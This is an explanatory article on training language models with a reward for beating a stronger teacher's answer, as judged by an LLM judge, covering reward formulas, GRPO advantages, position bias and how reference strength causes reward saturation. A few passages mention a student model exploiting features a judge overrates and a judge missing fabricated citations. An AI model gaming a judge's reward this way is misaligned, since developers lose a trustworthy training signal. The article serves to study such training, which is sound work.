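# Judging a Model's Answers Against a Stronger Teacher's as a Training Reward, and the Risks

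## What does it mean to reward a model for beating a stronger model's answer?

Rewarding a language model for beating a stronger model's answer is a form of reinforcement learning. The model in training (the student, or the policy) answers a prompt that a more capable model, the teacher, has already answered. A judge, usually also a language model, decides which answer is better, and the student earns a reward when its answer wins. Developers use the method for essays, stories, open-ended chat and instruction following, where nobody can write an answer key.

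### One comparison from start to finish

In *Writing-RL*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to write long texts this way. Suppose the prompt asks for a short essay on whether a town should close its public library to save money. The student writes four paragraphs on the benefits of reading. The teacher's essay, which the researchers generated and stored before training began, estimates how much the closure would save and then discusses who would lose by it. The judge receives the prompt, both essays and an instruction to compare them on qualities such as relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity. It writes a short explanation, then a letter indicating which essay is better or that they tie. Here it picks the teacher's essay, so the student's reward is 0. A tie would have given 0.5 and a win 1.

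During training, the student receives only that number, not the teacher's essay or the judge's explanation. The learning algorithm adjusts the student's weights to make answers that scored better than expected more likely and the others less likely. Over thousands of essays, the student gradually shifts towards whatever kind of essay wins the comparison.

A rollout is one complete answer sampled from the student during training, and the reference answer is the text it has to beat. Training is on-policy when the student learns from its own current rollouts and off-policy when it learns from text another model wrote. A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked.

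A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which its answers beat another model's. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) defines it as an average over the prompts, the model's possible answers and the opponent's possible answers. A judge decides which answer wins each comparison. A win rate of 60% therefore means little unless you know the prompts, the opponent and the judge.

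### Where no program can check the answer

A program can check a maths answer against the known result and can run tests on code, but it can't check an essay in either way. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model with 456 billion parameters, divides its training data accordingly. Rules checked the mathematics, logic puzzles and programming. For creative writing and other prompts without a correct answer, MiniMax generated candidate answers with its own and others' models and used a tournament to choose one as the reference. A judge then scored each answer from the model in training −1 if it was worse than the reference, 0 if it was similar and 1 if it was better. If an instruction included a constraint that a rule could test, a rule tested it and the judge assessed the rest.

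("Teacher" is a slightly loose word for this arrangement. The reference was a good answer from a pool, and nothing guaranteed that its writer was stronger than the student.)

The judge's verdict on an essay is a much noisier signal than a unit test. When Lei and colleagues tested their judge on 300 samples, its verdict matched the majority of five human annotators 75% of the time. The annotators did not always agree with one another, so some of the gap is probably a matter of taste.

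### The scores behind the comparisons

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer, and a reward model is any model that supplies one. It can do so by issuing verdicts, as in the library example, or by learning a score for single answers from a large collection of preference pairs. The second route needs an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every answer a hidden score s and sets

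P(a beats b) = sigmoid(s(a) − s(b)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Equal scores give each answer an even chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the better answer about a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. The assumption also means that the win probabilities for some pairs determine those for others. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath, if A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7, then A must beat C with probability about 0.778.

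*Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method based on this formula. The method first finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, then trains the policy to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model.

Lei and colleagues did not fit such scores, since their judge compared the texts directly, but the formula is still a good way to think about their method. If the teacher's answer stays fixed, s(b) is constant, so the student can win more often only by raising s(a). Zhang and Ranganath prove a stronger result, that under Bradley-Terry the policy that does best against one opponent does best against every opponent. In theory, then, the choice of teacher does not change which policy is best, though a teacher could still limit the student in practice.

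The assumption that scores can represent a judge's preferences is a weak point. A judge may prefer answer a to b, b to c, and c to a, as in rock-paper-scissors, and Rosset and colleagues stress that no set of scores can represent such a cycle. Where cycles occur, training against a particular opponent may teach the student to beat that opponent and little else.

### From human choices to a fixed opponent

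The first judges were people. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of short clips of a simulated agent's behaviour, fitted a reward model to the choices, and used that model's scores to train the agent. Researchers then applied the same method to language models. In 2022 and 2023, groups at Anthropic and Google had a language model make some or all of the choices, which is called AI feedback.

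Cost explains much of the change. Lei and colleagues trained for about 400 steps on batches of 32, which would require roughly 13,000 verdicts if each answer needed one. The judge cost about $54 for a full run, or less than half a cent per verdict, which is too little to pay a human annotator to read two long essays.

Meanwhile, researchers had also begun using language models to judge finished models. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) published judging prompts that others, including Lei and colleagues, still adapt. Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a fixed list of prompts and one fixed opponent, and report how often a judge prefers the new model's answer to the opponent's. Current versions of both remain in use. *RRC* (2026), a study of reward models for open-ended tasks, treats them as common tests for models trained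 this way.

Training a model to beat a teacher's answers more or less turns one of these benchmarks into the training reward. This is convenient, but it means the model is now optimised for a win rate that was previously used only for measurement.

### Three jobs, sometimes one model

This kind of training involves writing the reference answers, judging the student's answers during training, and evaluating the student afterward. One model can do all three jobs, or several can share them. Much confusion comes from papers and readers failing to distinguish between these jobs.

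Rosset and colleagues used GPT-4 both to write the teacher's answers and to compare them with the student's. They turned these comparisons into preference pairs rather than numerical rewards. They measured the student on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the fixed opponent was GPT-4-Turbo, a later model of the same family. After adjusting for answer length, the win rate rose from 7% to 33%. That is a large gain for a model with 7 billion parameters, and some of it is surely real improvement. But the student had learned during training what GPT-4 prefers to its own answers, and a win rate against GPT-4-Turbo cannot show how much of the gain would remain with a different model family.

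Lei and colleagues separated the roles more carefully. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-Plus wrote references, Qwen-Plus judged during training, and other judges scored the trained models. They explain that benchmarks often use GPT and Claude models as judges, so using a GPT judge in training would have biased the evaluation. On 100 prompts, human raters preferred the trained models to the best competitors.

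Even so, the separation is incomplete. Qwen-Plus wrote some of the reference answers in the contests it judged. The specialised critic that scores WritingBench, one of the three benchmarks, had earlier helped select the training prompts and rank the references by quality. These overlaps are easy to miss, though neither seems serious enough to invalidate the results.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) offers some evidence from creative writing of how much the choice of evaluator can matter. Students were trained on the verdicts of small judges, which compared two of the student's own answers rather than comparing its answer with a teacher's. A separate, larger model then rated the results on an Elo scale, as used in chess. In one run, the rating of a student with 4 billion parameters rose to 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460, while the same judge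 kept giving rewards that would not, on their own, have revealed the fall.

They also found that a model can be better at judging but less useful for training. Judges that reasoned before each verdict agreed more often with the large evaluator on a fixed set of human-written stories, but in seven of eight matched settings, the judges that answered immediately produced the students with the higher peak rating. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The evaluator is also a model, and it matched the ordering of Reddit votes on 79% of held-out story pairs. I would therefore not rely on the exact ratings, but the case for a separate evaluator does not depend on them.

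### Other ways to learn from a stronger model

According to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026), a supervisor can supply an answer, judge a response, or predict a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). This division helps show how the method relates to similar ones.

In supervised fine-tuning, the student learns to predict the teacher's answer token by token, and training doesn't use the student's own answers. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* likens this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but occur in positions that a novice rarely reaches. Reinforcement learning is closer to playing one's own games and being told only the result.

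Lei and colleagues compared further fine-tuning on reference answers with reinforcement learning against the same answers. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen student started with an average of 82.17 on three writing benchmarks, and scored 82.00 after further fine-tuning and 84.49 after reinforcement learning. A Llama student started at 84.04, and scored 84.07 after fine-tuning and 87.29 after reinforcement learning. Copying was still useful at an earlier stage. Both students had already been fine-tuned on writing data, which had raised the Qwen model's score from 69.88, a much larger gain than reinforcement learning added.

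In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher usually assigns a probability to each token the student chose. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this sampled-token version as the most common implementation. A verdict of win, tie or loss carries at most about 1.6 bits of information, however long the answer, whereas token probabilities show roughly where the student departed from what the teacher would have written. This can save a lot of computing. Thinking Machines quotes figures from the Qwen3 developers in which distillation reached 74.4% on a mathematics competition with 1,800 hours of processor time, compared with 67.6% for reinforcement learning with 17,920 hours.

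*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of the strongest models return only text. That limited access is enough to compare answers. The paper adds that a single preference indicates how good an answer is but not what it lacks. The student in the library example would have to learn by trial and error that its essay never mentioned money.

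A judge can also mark a single answer without comparing it to another, a format that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists beside pairwise comparison. But an "8 out of 10" for a poem has no fixed meaning, which *UniCreative* (2026) gives as a reason for using comparisons. In the experiment by Lei and colleagues, marks for single answers raised the WritingBench score from 83.71 to 84.50, and comparisons with a reference raised it to 86.98. The judge that gave marks saw no reference answer, so the result cannot separate the benefit of comparing from the benefit of seeing a good answer.

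In the guide's remaining format, which falls between the others, the judge sees a reference but still gives a mark. Zheng and colleagues wrote a prompt like this that tells the judge to compare the answer with the reference, correct any mistakes and then rate the answer from 1 to 10. Their prompt uses the reference as an answer key, but in training against a teacher, the student is trying to beat the reference and may produce a better answer.

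Finally, a judge can compare the student's rollouts with each other, which requires no teacher. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) includes a baseline that compares all the rollouts for a prompt in pairs and rewards each with its win rate. The training algorithm, GRPO, then reinforces the rollouts that score above their group's average. But the average win rate within a group is always one half, however good or bad the rollouts are, so the reward can't reflect improvement in the whole group. Comparing the rollouts with a teacher's answer that stays the same throughout training can capture that improvement.

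## How does a comparison with the teacher's answer become a number to train on?

Training repeats the comparison from the library example many times. The model produces several rollouts for each prompt, and the learning algorithm uses the differences between their rewards. *MiniMax-M1* describes this process for a large model, and several later model reports describe similar ones.

### Collecting the reference answers

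MiniMax assembled 25,000 prompts for general tasks. Some had a correct answer that a rule could not reliably recognise, such as a science answer with several valid forms. For these, the judge checked each rollout against the known answer. The other prompts had no correct answer, so MiniMax chose a reference for each from its pool of candidates.

MiniMax first built the judge, refining its criteria and prompt against annotators' blind preferences between answers. After training the judge, it picked the references through a Swiss-style tournament, in which each round pairs candidates with similar records and nobody is eliminated. Four rounds with sixteen candidates take 32 comparisons, for example, while comparing every pair would take 120.

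The order of events suggests that the trained judge decided the matches. If so, the judge's biases affect the reward twice. An answer with a feature that the judge overrates is more likely to become the reference, and the student then has to match that feature to win.

### From verdicts to rewards

In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a model report from StepFun, each batch of human-preference tasks held 512 prompts with 8 rollouts per prompt, for a total of 4,096 comparisons with fixed references.

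For example, a judging prompt in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Response A as a model-generated answer that may need improvement and Response B as a high-quality reference. The judge may still choose A if it follows the user more closely, is safer, or better fits the requested style. The comparison is not blind, because the labels indicate which answer ought to be better.

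Developers then have to assign a number to each verdict, and their choices differ mostly for ties. MiniMax's scale of −1, 0 and 1 puts a tie halfway between a loss and a win. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026), which describes a model with 3 billion parameters, uses a binary reward for outperforming the reference. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), which describes CompassMax-V3-Thinking, gives 1 for a win or a tie and 0 for a loss. After its developers added 6,000 examples of ties to the judge's training data, the judge recognised 98.8% of ties.

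StepFun used a graded reward, the estimated probability that the rollout beats the reference. It set the reward to zero for answers with fabricated citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language, which a judge might not penalize in an otherwise attractive answer.

During this stage, Nanbeige's published score on Arena-Hard V2 rose from 66.6 to 73.8 and on Multi-Challenge, a test of longer conversations, from 47.7 to 55.1, while its score on a coding benchmark fell from 66.0 to 65.6. The previous stage had used a reward model that scored single answers. The new stage changed the judge, its training data and the form of the reward, so the gain is not all due to comparison with a reference.

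### From rewards to an update

A reward of 1 means little by itself. If every rollout for a prompt beat the reference, a win is unremarkable, and if only one did, that rollout deserves attention. GRPO makes this adjustment by computing an advantage for each rollout i in a group:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / sd(R),

where R_i is the rollout's reward and sd is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

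Suppose eight rollouts of the library essay produce two wins, one tie and five losses on MiniMax's scale. The mean reward is −0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.86, so each win gets an advantage of 1.60, the tie 0.44 and each loss −0.73. The tie's advantage is positive because the student lost most of the comparisons. If the student later had five wins, one tie and two losses, a tie would get −0.44, and the update would make that essay less likely.

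Rewards of −1, 0, 1 give the same advantages as the library example's 0, 0.5, 1, because doubling every reward and subtracting 1 changes only the mean and the spread, and the formula removes both changes. Merging ties with wins or losses does change the advantages. In the first group above, counting the tie as a win would raise its advantage from 0.44 to 1.29, and counting it as a loss would lower it to −0.58.

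The algorithm then raises the probability of every token in a rollout if the advantage is positive and lowers it if negative. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so when an essay wins because of its argument, its dull opening paragraph gets the same credit.

MiniMax modified this last step. It made 16 rounds of updates on each batch of rollouts, so the student drifted away from the version that wrote the rollouts. Standard GRPO corrects for this drift with the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, and ignores some tokens whose ratio has moved too far. In MiniMax's early experiments, the ignored tokens were often rare words such as "However" and "Wait", where the model changes its line of reasoning. MiniMax's alternative, CISPO, caps the ratio and still trains on those tokens. MiniMax began training with tasks that rules could check and gradually mixed in tasks that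 needed a judge.

GRPO also avoids a difficulty with PPO, an older algorithm that uses a second network, the value model, to predict the reward. The reward depends on a reference answer that the student never sees, so anyone using PPO must decide whether to show that answer to the value model. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, tried both options. Showing it the reference gave better results on five of six abilities, including 39.5 against 36.8 on reasoning. The version without the reference also relied on an imperfect approximation of the judge, which probably explains some of the gap. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead of a value model. Every rollout in the group is compared with the same reference, so the average already reflects how hard that reference is to beat.

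### What the student is maximising

Let x be a prompt, y the student's answer and t the teacher's. If a win pays 1 and a loss pays 0, the student's expected reward is

J = E[ P(the judge prefers y to t, given x) ],

which is the student's win rate against the teacher, averaged over prompts and both models' possible answers. If ties pay one half, J also includes half the chance of a tie. MiniMax's scale gives the chance of a win minus the chance of a loss, which has the same maximum.

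With one stored answer per prompt, the average over the teacher's answers is estimated from a single sample. If the teacher happened to write a poor essay about the library, the model's essays on that prompt are compared throughout training with one that is easy to beat.

A single verdict is also a noisy estimate of the probability inside the formula. A rollout with a 60% chance of winning receives 1 six times in ten and 0 otherwise. Xu and colleagues removed this noise by reading the probability directly. Their judge answers "yes" or "no" to whether one answer is better than another, and the reward comes from the probabilities it assigns to those words:

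r(y) = ½ [ p("yes" to "is y better than t?") + p("no" to "is t better than y?") ].

The rollout now gets about 0.6 every time. Xu and colleagues used the best of several answers from the student's own starting model as the reference, but the formula would work equally well with a teacher's answer.

A 70-billion-parameter model trained with the method scored 52.3 overall on ByteDance's internal tests, compared with 50.9 for PPO trained on scores for single answers. Results on public benchmarks were mixed, with a reasoning score rising from 50.2 to 54.2 and a coding score falling from 47.4 to 45.9. Because the baseline did not use comparisons, we cannot tell from these results how much of the difference came from reading probabilities and how much from comparing answers.

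Using the probability of the judge's verdict as the reward works badly when the judge reasons before it answers. Once the judge has written that the second essay is deeper, its final letter is nearly certain, so the probability is close to 0 or 1. The uncertainty is in which argument the judge writes. *RRC* describes this collapse and also objects that the probability of a verdict measures the judge's confidence, which may not match the gap in quality. *RRC* counts wins instead, either against the other rollouts or against a few stored "anchor" answers. Compared with probability-based rewards, this raised the win rate from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 8.0% to 11.2% on Arena-Hard V2.

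StepFun kept both the reasoning and the graded reward by training its judge to output a confidence score after it reasons. A developer without such a judge can average several verdicts, although this takes more compute. For an evenly matched pair, the average of four independent verdicts still has a standard error of 0.25.

### When the teacher cancels out

Suppose that a developer has a Bradley-Terry reward model and defines the reward as the rollout's lead over the teacher. This looks like training against a teacher. Write s_i for the rollout's score, s_T for the teacher's and s̄ for the group's average score. Then:

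R_i = s_i − s_T

mean(R) = s̄ − s_T

R_i − mean(R) = s_i − s̄

The teacher has disappeared. The standard deviation doesn't depend on s_T either, because subtracting one number from every reward leaves the spread unchanged. The developer could replace the teacher's essay with a blank page and the student would receive exactly the same updates. (This assumes that each answer keeps its score whatever stands beside it. A judge that reads both texts and then marks each may mark a rollout differently beside a different reference, and then the cancellation fails.)

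A win probability behaves differently because the sigmoid is steep near an even match and flat far from it. The table shows GRPO advantages for four rollouts with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| Reward | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead over any teacher | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| Win probability, teacher at −3 | −1.64 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Win probability, teacher at 1.5 | −1.32 | −0.51 | 0.51 | 1.32 |
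| Win probability, teacher at 6 | −0.92 | −0.68 | −0.04 | 1.64 |

The rollouts rank in the same order in all four rows, but which one stands out depends on the teacher's strength. Three rollouts beat a weak teacher almost every time, so the worst one stands out. With a strong teacher, the best one stands out, and the update mostly reinforces that single essay.

Even the strong teacher's row looks reasonable, although its win probabilities range only from 0.2% to 4.7%, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. This is fine if the probabilities are exact, but it magnifies any error in them by the same factor.

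The teacher's level matters far more when the reward is a sampled verdict than when it is a probability, and it doesn't matter at all when the reward is a difference in scores. If each rollout gets one verdict, drawn with the probabilities above, all four lose to the teacher at 6 in about 93% of groups. The rewards are then all the same, which is called saturation, so every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from the prompt. Against the teacher at 1.5, all four verdicts agree in only 7% of groups.

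Xu and colleagues regard the flat ends of the sigmoid as a safeguard. When the student's answer already scores far above the teacher's, further improvement barely changes the reward, so the student gains little reward by further exploiting whatever features the judge scores highly. This argument fits PPO better than GRPO, because GRPO rescales each prompt's rewards and so restores much of the signal that the sigmoid suppressed.

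### The order of the two answers

The order in which the judge reads the two answers can affect its verdict. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score pairs of texts in both orders, so an unbiased judge would favour each position half the time. Claude scored the first text higher in about 60% of cases. Their own judge, after initial fine-tuning, tended to favour the second.

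The effect of position bias depends on how the rollouts are placed. Suppose the favoured position adds a constant b to an answer's lead, so that a rollout shown there wins with probability sigmoid(s_i − s_T + b). If every rollout is shown there, as in the judging prompt that always shows the student's answer as Response A, the bias has the same effect as lowering the teacher's score by b, and it favours no rollout over another. If the order is random for each rollout, chance affects how rollouts in the same group compare. A judge that prefers the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time has a b of about 0.4. Two identical rollouts, each as good as the teacher's answer, would then have a 60% and a 40% chance of winning if one were shown first and the other second. Real position bias is probably less regular than a constant b, so a fixed order doesn't fully solve the problem.

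The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judgments. The formula used by Xu and colleagues uses both orders, and it gives an answer identical to the reference exactly 0.5. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) treats contradictory verdicts as a tie and drops both answers from the update. That avoids rewarding noise but loses data on close pairs, where contradictions are most likely.

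Developers can also train the judge to give the same verdict whichever answer comes first. Xu and colleagues put both orders of each pair in the same training batch and penalized the squared difference between the two probabilities. The Nanbeige developers used a similar penalty, and MiniMax cleaned its judge's training data by checking whether verdicts stayed consistent when the answers switched positions. On unfamiliar prompts, the judge trained by Xu and colleagues was still more accurate in one order (74.4%) than in the other (70.5%), so this training reduces but doesn't remove the need to judge each pair in both orders.

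### Doing without a teacher

A developer can also use one of the student's own rollouts as the opponent. Jia and colleagues considered a fixed reference, taken from the better answers in an earlier group, but rejected it because the student's answers soon surpassed it. Their method picks one rollout at random from the current group and compares the others with it. A rollout that wins gets 1 and any other gets −1. The method uses these numbers as advantages without averaging or rescaling them.

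This relies on wins and losses roughly balancing. They do on average, but often not within a group, because a random member may be the best or worst of its group. The researchers therefore discard any group of 16 in which 13 or more verdicts agree. Even if the judge ranked the rollouts perfectly consistently, this rule would discard about two in five groups after the developer had paid to generate and judge them.

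The method still raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had not been fine-tuned from 1.23 to 3.84 on the researchers' own writing test, while GRPO with a conventional reward model reached 2.83. The conventional run scored higher on the public WritingBench, 8.87 against 8.29, but Jia and colleagues report that some of its text had degenerated into gibberish. With a fine-tuned starting model, human raters favored the new method by a small margin, preferring its answer in 28 of 166 cases and the conventional method's in 18, and rating the rest equal. The experiment changed both the judge and the algorithm, so it cannot show that a random rollout is a better opponent than a teacher's answer.

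*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares every answer to a prompt with every other and uses each answer's share of wins as its reward. The student writes four answers to each prompt and judges each of the six pairs itself four times, twice in each order. It also gets a reward for verdicts that agree with the overall ranking, so it trains as a writer and a judge together.

Training this way raised the length-controlled win rate (adjusted for answer length) of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 52.37% to 59.90%. A Qwen model four times the size scored 62.16% without this training. The smaller model reached 54.50% when trained without the reward for judging and 54.01% when trained without the swapped orders. Without the swapped orders, the judge also developed a preference for the second answer, and when the student is its own judge, nothing outside the training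 loop would correct that preference.

Comparing the rollouts with one another keeps the opposing answers at the student's level. For the four rollouts in the table, the resulting win rates give advantages of −1.33, −0.48, 0.48 and 1.33, almost the same as those from the evenly matched teacher. The win rates never saturate as long as the judge can tell the rollouts apart. However, judging every pair of 16 rollouts in both orders takes 240 verdicts, compared with 32 when each rollout is judged against a single teacher's answer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a version that takes 30 verdicts by pairing one random "pivot" rollout with each of the others.

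Cao and colleagues go further and split the group into random pairs, so 16 rollouts need only 16 verdicts. But a mediocre answer then earns full reward if it is paired with a bad one. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a study of reward models for image generation, raises this as a general objection to sparse comparisons, since the reward depends on which answer each one is compared with. Using a teacher's answer at least means that every rollout for a prompt is compared with the same answer.

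The teacher's essay may also help the judge detect what the library essays leave out. If none of the library essays mentions money, a judge given only those essays may not detect the omission, but the teacher's essay includes the missing argument. The first rollout that discusses the cost is then more likely to get credit for it.

Developers benefit most from seeing progress against a fixed teacher, because they can plot the group's average reward over time. GRPO subtracts that average before each update, so a general improvement doesn't directly affect what the student learns. Jia and colleagues, who had no fixed opponent, trained a separate reward model to follow their student's progress.

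## How strong should the teacher be?

A reference answer is useful for training only if some of the student's rollouts beat it and others don't. The evidence so far favours references near the student's own level. In the most direct experiment, training against the strongest references made the student worse than it was before. However, that experiment is small, and one of its results is hard to reconcile with the researchers' explanation.

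### Saturation at both ends

Suppose the student's four library essays have hidden scores of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and each gets a single verdict, win or lose. Against a teacher scoring 1, the Bradley-Terry formula gives them win probabilities of 27%, 38%, 50% and 62%. All four win in 0.27 × 0.38 × 0.50 × 0.62 ≈ 3% of groups, and all four lose in 0.73 × 0.62 × 0.50 × 0.38 ≈ 9%. So about 12% of groups have identical verdicts and give no signal.

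Against a teacher scoring 5, the best of the four essays wins only 2.9% of the time and the worst 0.7%, and all four lose in about 94% of groups. A teacher that is far too weak causes the same problem, because all four essays usually win.

| Teacher's score | Student's win rate | All four win | All four lose | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3.5 | 98% | 94% | under 1% | 94% |
| −1.5 | 89% | 63% | under 1% | 63% |
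| 1 | 44% | 3% | 9% | 12% |
| 3 | 11% | under 1% | 63% | 63% |
| 5 | 2% | under 1% | 94% | 94% |

Developers can't see the scores, but they can see the win rate. In this example, a win rate near 10% or 90% leaves more than half the groups without a signal. Larger groups help if the mismatch is moderate. With 16 rollouts, four at each score, the share of groups without a signal falls from 63% to 16% against the teacher that scores 3, but only from 94% to 77% against the teacher that scores 5.

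The few groups that carry a signal are as reliable as before, at least under Bradley-Terry. When exactly one of the four essays wins, it is the best one a little under half the time, whatever the teacher's score, because that score cancels out of the odds. But these groups are so rare with the teacher at 5 that a developer would have to generate and judge about fourteen times as many groups as with the teacher at 1 to get the same number of useful ones.

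Using the judge's win probabilities, as Xu and colleagues did, reduces the problem because probabilities rarely tie, but GRPO magnifies any errors in them along with the real differences. The standard deviation of the four probabilities is 13 percentage points against the teacher at 1, but under 1 point against the teacher at 5. If the judge's probabilities vary by a point for reasons unrelated to quality, that variation is larger than the real differences against the teacher at 5.

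Occasional errors by the judge also make single verdicts less reliable. If the judge gives the wrong verdict at random 2% of the time, more than half of the wins against the teacher at 5 are mistakes. Averaging repeated verdicts helps, but it can take a lot of them. To separate the best essay from the worst by two standard errors, a developer would need about 14 verdicts for each essay against the teacher at 1 and about 275 against the teacher at 5.

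(Some errors don't depend on the teacher in this way. A judge that overrates an essay by half a point on the hidden scale distorts the comparison with the other essays by about as much under either teacher.)

### The same problem in benchmarks

Benchmark designers face a similar choice when they pick the fixed opponent, or anchor, for a test such as Arena-Hard. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 models as anchors on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. They had five judges compare every pair of models on every prompt (866,250 comparisons) and ranked the models from the results. They then checked how closely the ranking from each single anchor matched this full ranking.

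The two rankings agree most when the anchor is a mid-ranked model, and less when it ranks near the top or bottom. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the correlation between them was 0.957 when the anchor was the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B and 0.818 when it was o3, the strongest model. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave almost no information about which of the others was better.

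Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a comparison informative when two models get different verdicts against the anchor. With o3 as the anchor, only 45% of comparisons were informative, compared with 61% for o3 Mini, the best anchor on this measure. They calculate that detecting a 55–45 difference between two models takes 617 informative prompts. With o3, this requires 1,372 prompts in total, nearly twice as many as the benchmark has.

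The study covers evaluation, not training, but the same arithmetic applies with rollouts in place of models. In the worked example, two essays get different verdicts about 50% of the time against the teacher at 1 and 3% against the teacher at 5. Saturation is probably worse in training, because several answers from one student differ less than answers from 22 models. GRPO also needs differences within each prompt's group, while a benchmark can average over hundreds of prompts.

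Two of the practical findings also seem likely to transfer to training. The best anchor was close in ability to the models it was compared with, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise choosing a new one as the models improve. The same advice would probably apply to a teacher, because the student should improve during training. The researchers also found that ten prompts were enough to identify the least informative anchors. A developer could run a similar check before training by judging a few rollouts against each candidate teacher and counting how often the verdicts differ.

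### The direct test

Lei and colleagues tested how the strength of the references affects training. They kept the reward of 1, 0.5 or 0 and the Qwen-Plus judge from the library example, and trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student against four sets of fixed references. One set came from the student's starting model, one from Qwen-Plus and one from DeepSeek-R1. The fourth contained the best answer to each prompt from any of their candidate models, as scored by the WritingBench critic.

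| References | WritingBench score after training |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 83.71 |
| Student's own starting model | 86.80 |
| Qwen-Plus | 87.02 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
| Best available answer | 82.51 |

The pattern is odd enough to make one suspect that the rows have slipped, but they appear to be in order. The paper reports 87.02 for the same Qwen-Plus set-up in two other experiments. (Another version of the paper gives 86.98.)

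Lei and colleagues explain these results by saturation at both ends. They write that a student compared against its own early answers soon wins almost every time and stops improving, while one compared against the best references wins too rarely to learn. The low score of 82.51 with the best references fits this explanation. The result with the student's own answers fits poorly, because it was only 0.22 below the best setting. If the reward did saturate there, it did so after the student had made more than nine tenths of the best setting's gain.

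More likely, Qwen-Plus was hardly stronger than the student. It scores 77.62 on WritingBench, well below the student's starting score of 83.71, although it scores higher than the student on the other two benchmarks. The first two reference sets may therefore have been about equally hard to beat. Lei and colleagues also placed the student's answer second in every comparison, because judges tend to favour the first. This made all the reference answers, even the student's own earlier ones, somewhat harder to beat than their quality alone would.

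A teacher that is too weak is also likely to limit training differently from one that is too strong, though the table of hidden scores doesn't show this. A student that starts level with its teacher can learn from both wins and losses, and its reward saturates only after it has improved, whereas a student that starts far below its teacher may never start improving. How much a weak teacher limits the student therefore depends on how long training lasts, and these runs lasted only about 400 steps.

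The best-reference run was probably an extreme case as well. To choose training prompts, Lei and colleagues scored answers from the student and several stronger models and kept the prompts where the best competitor was furthest ahead. With Qwen-Plus references, training on the 1,500 selected prompts gave a better score (87.02) than training on all 5,000 (85.64). But the selection also raised the average gap between the student and the best competitor from 3.64 to 9.16 points. Training on those prompts against the best available answers therefore combines the strongest competitors with the prompts where the student is furthest behind them.

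Sparse wins explain why the student failed to improve, but not why it ended 1.2 points below where it started. Lei and colleagues say that scarce rewards destabilised training. Accidental wins may also have contributed, since they make up a larger share of wins when genuine ones are rare. The experiment gives only one score per setting, which isn't enough to separate these causes from ordinary variation between runs. The result is still a reason for caution about choosing references by quality alone, as MiniMax's tournament does when it picks the best answer in the pool.

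### Moving to a harder reference after a win

Even a well-matched reference becomes too easy as the student improves. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) shows how quickly this can happen in mathematics, where the model is rewarded for correct answers. By step 80 of training, 443 more prompts had become saturated, while accuracy on a competition test had risen from 22% to 33%.

Lei and colleagues deal with this by giving each prompt its own ranked set of reference answers. Before training, the student's starting model and four stronger models each answer the prompt, and the critic ranks the five answers by score. The student's new answers are first compared with the lowest-ranked reference, which is usually about as good as what the student writes. The prompt moves to the next reference up only after the student wins a comparison, so one prompt can be on its third reference while another is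 still on its first.

The rule never moves a prompt back to an easier essay. A single lucky verdict can move the library prompt to a harder one, and if the student can't beat that essay, the prompt may provide no training signal for the rest of training. Requiring two wins in a row would make this rarer, but it would also slow the move to harder essays.

Lei and colleagues tested the schedule against two alternatives. One mixed references of different quality in no particular order. The other split the training set into two stages with references of different quality, regardless of how the student was doing.

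| Schedule | WritingBench | Creative writing | LongBench-Write | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 83.71 | 70.02 | 92.22 | 81.98 |
| Mixed references | 86.82 | 71.78 | 90.83 | 83.15 |
| Two fixed stages | 87.32 | 72.73 | 91.56 | 83.87 |
| Harder reference after each win | 87.23 | 73.19 | 93.06 | 84.49 |

The adaptive schedule has the best average, but most of its lead over the two fixed stages comes from LongBench-Write, and it is slightly behind on WritingBench. The starting model averages 81.98 here and 82.17 in the paper's main results, so gaps of a few tenths of a point may be noise.

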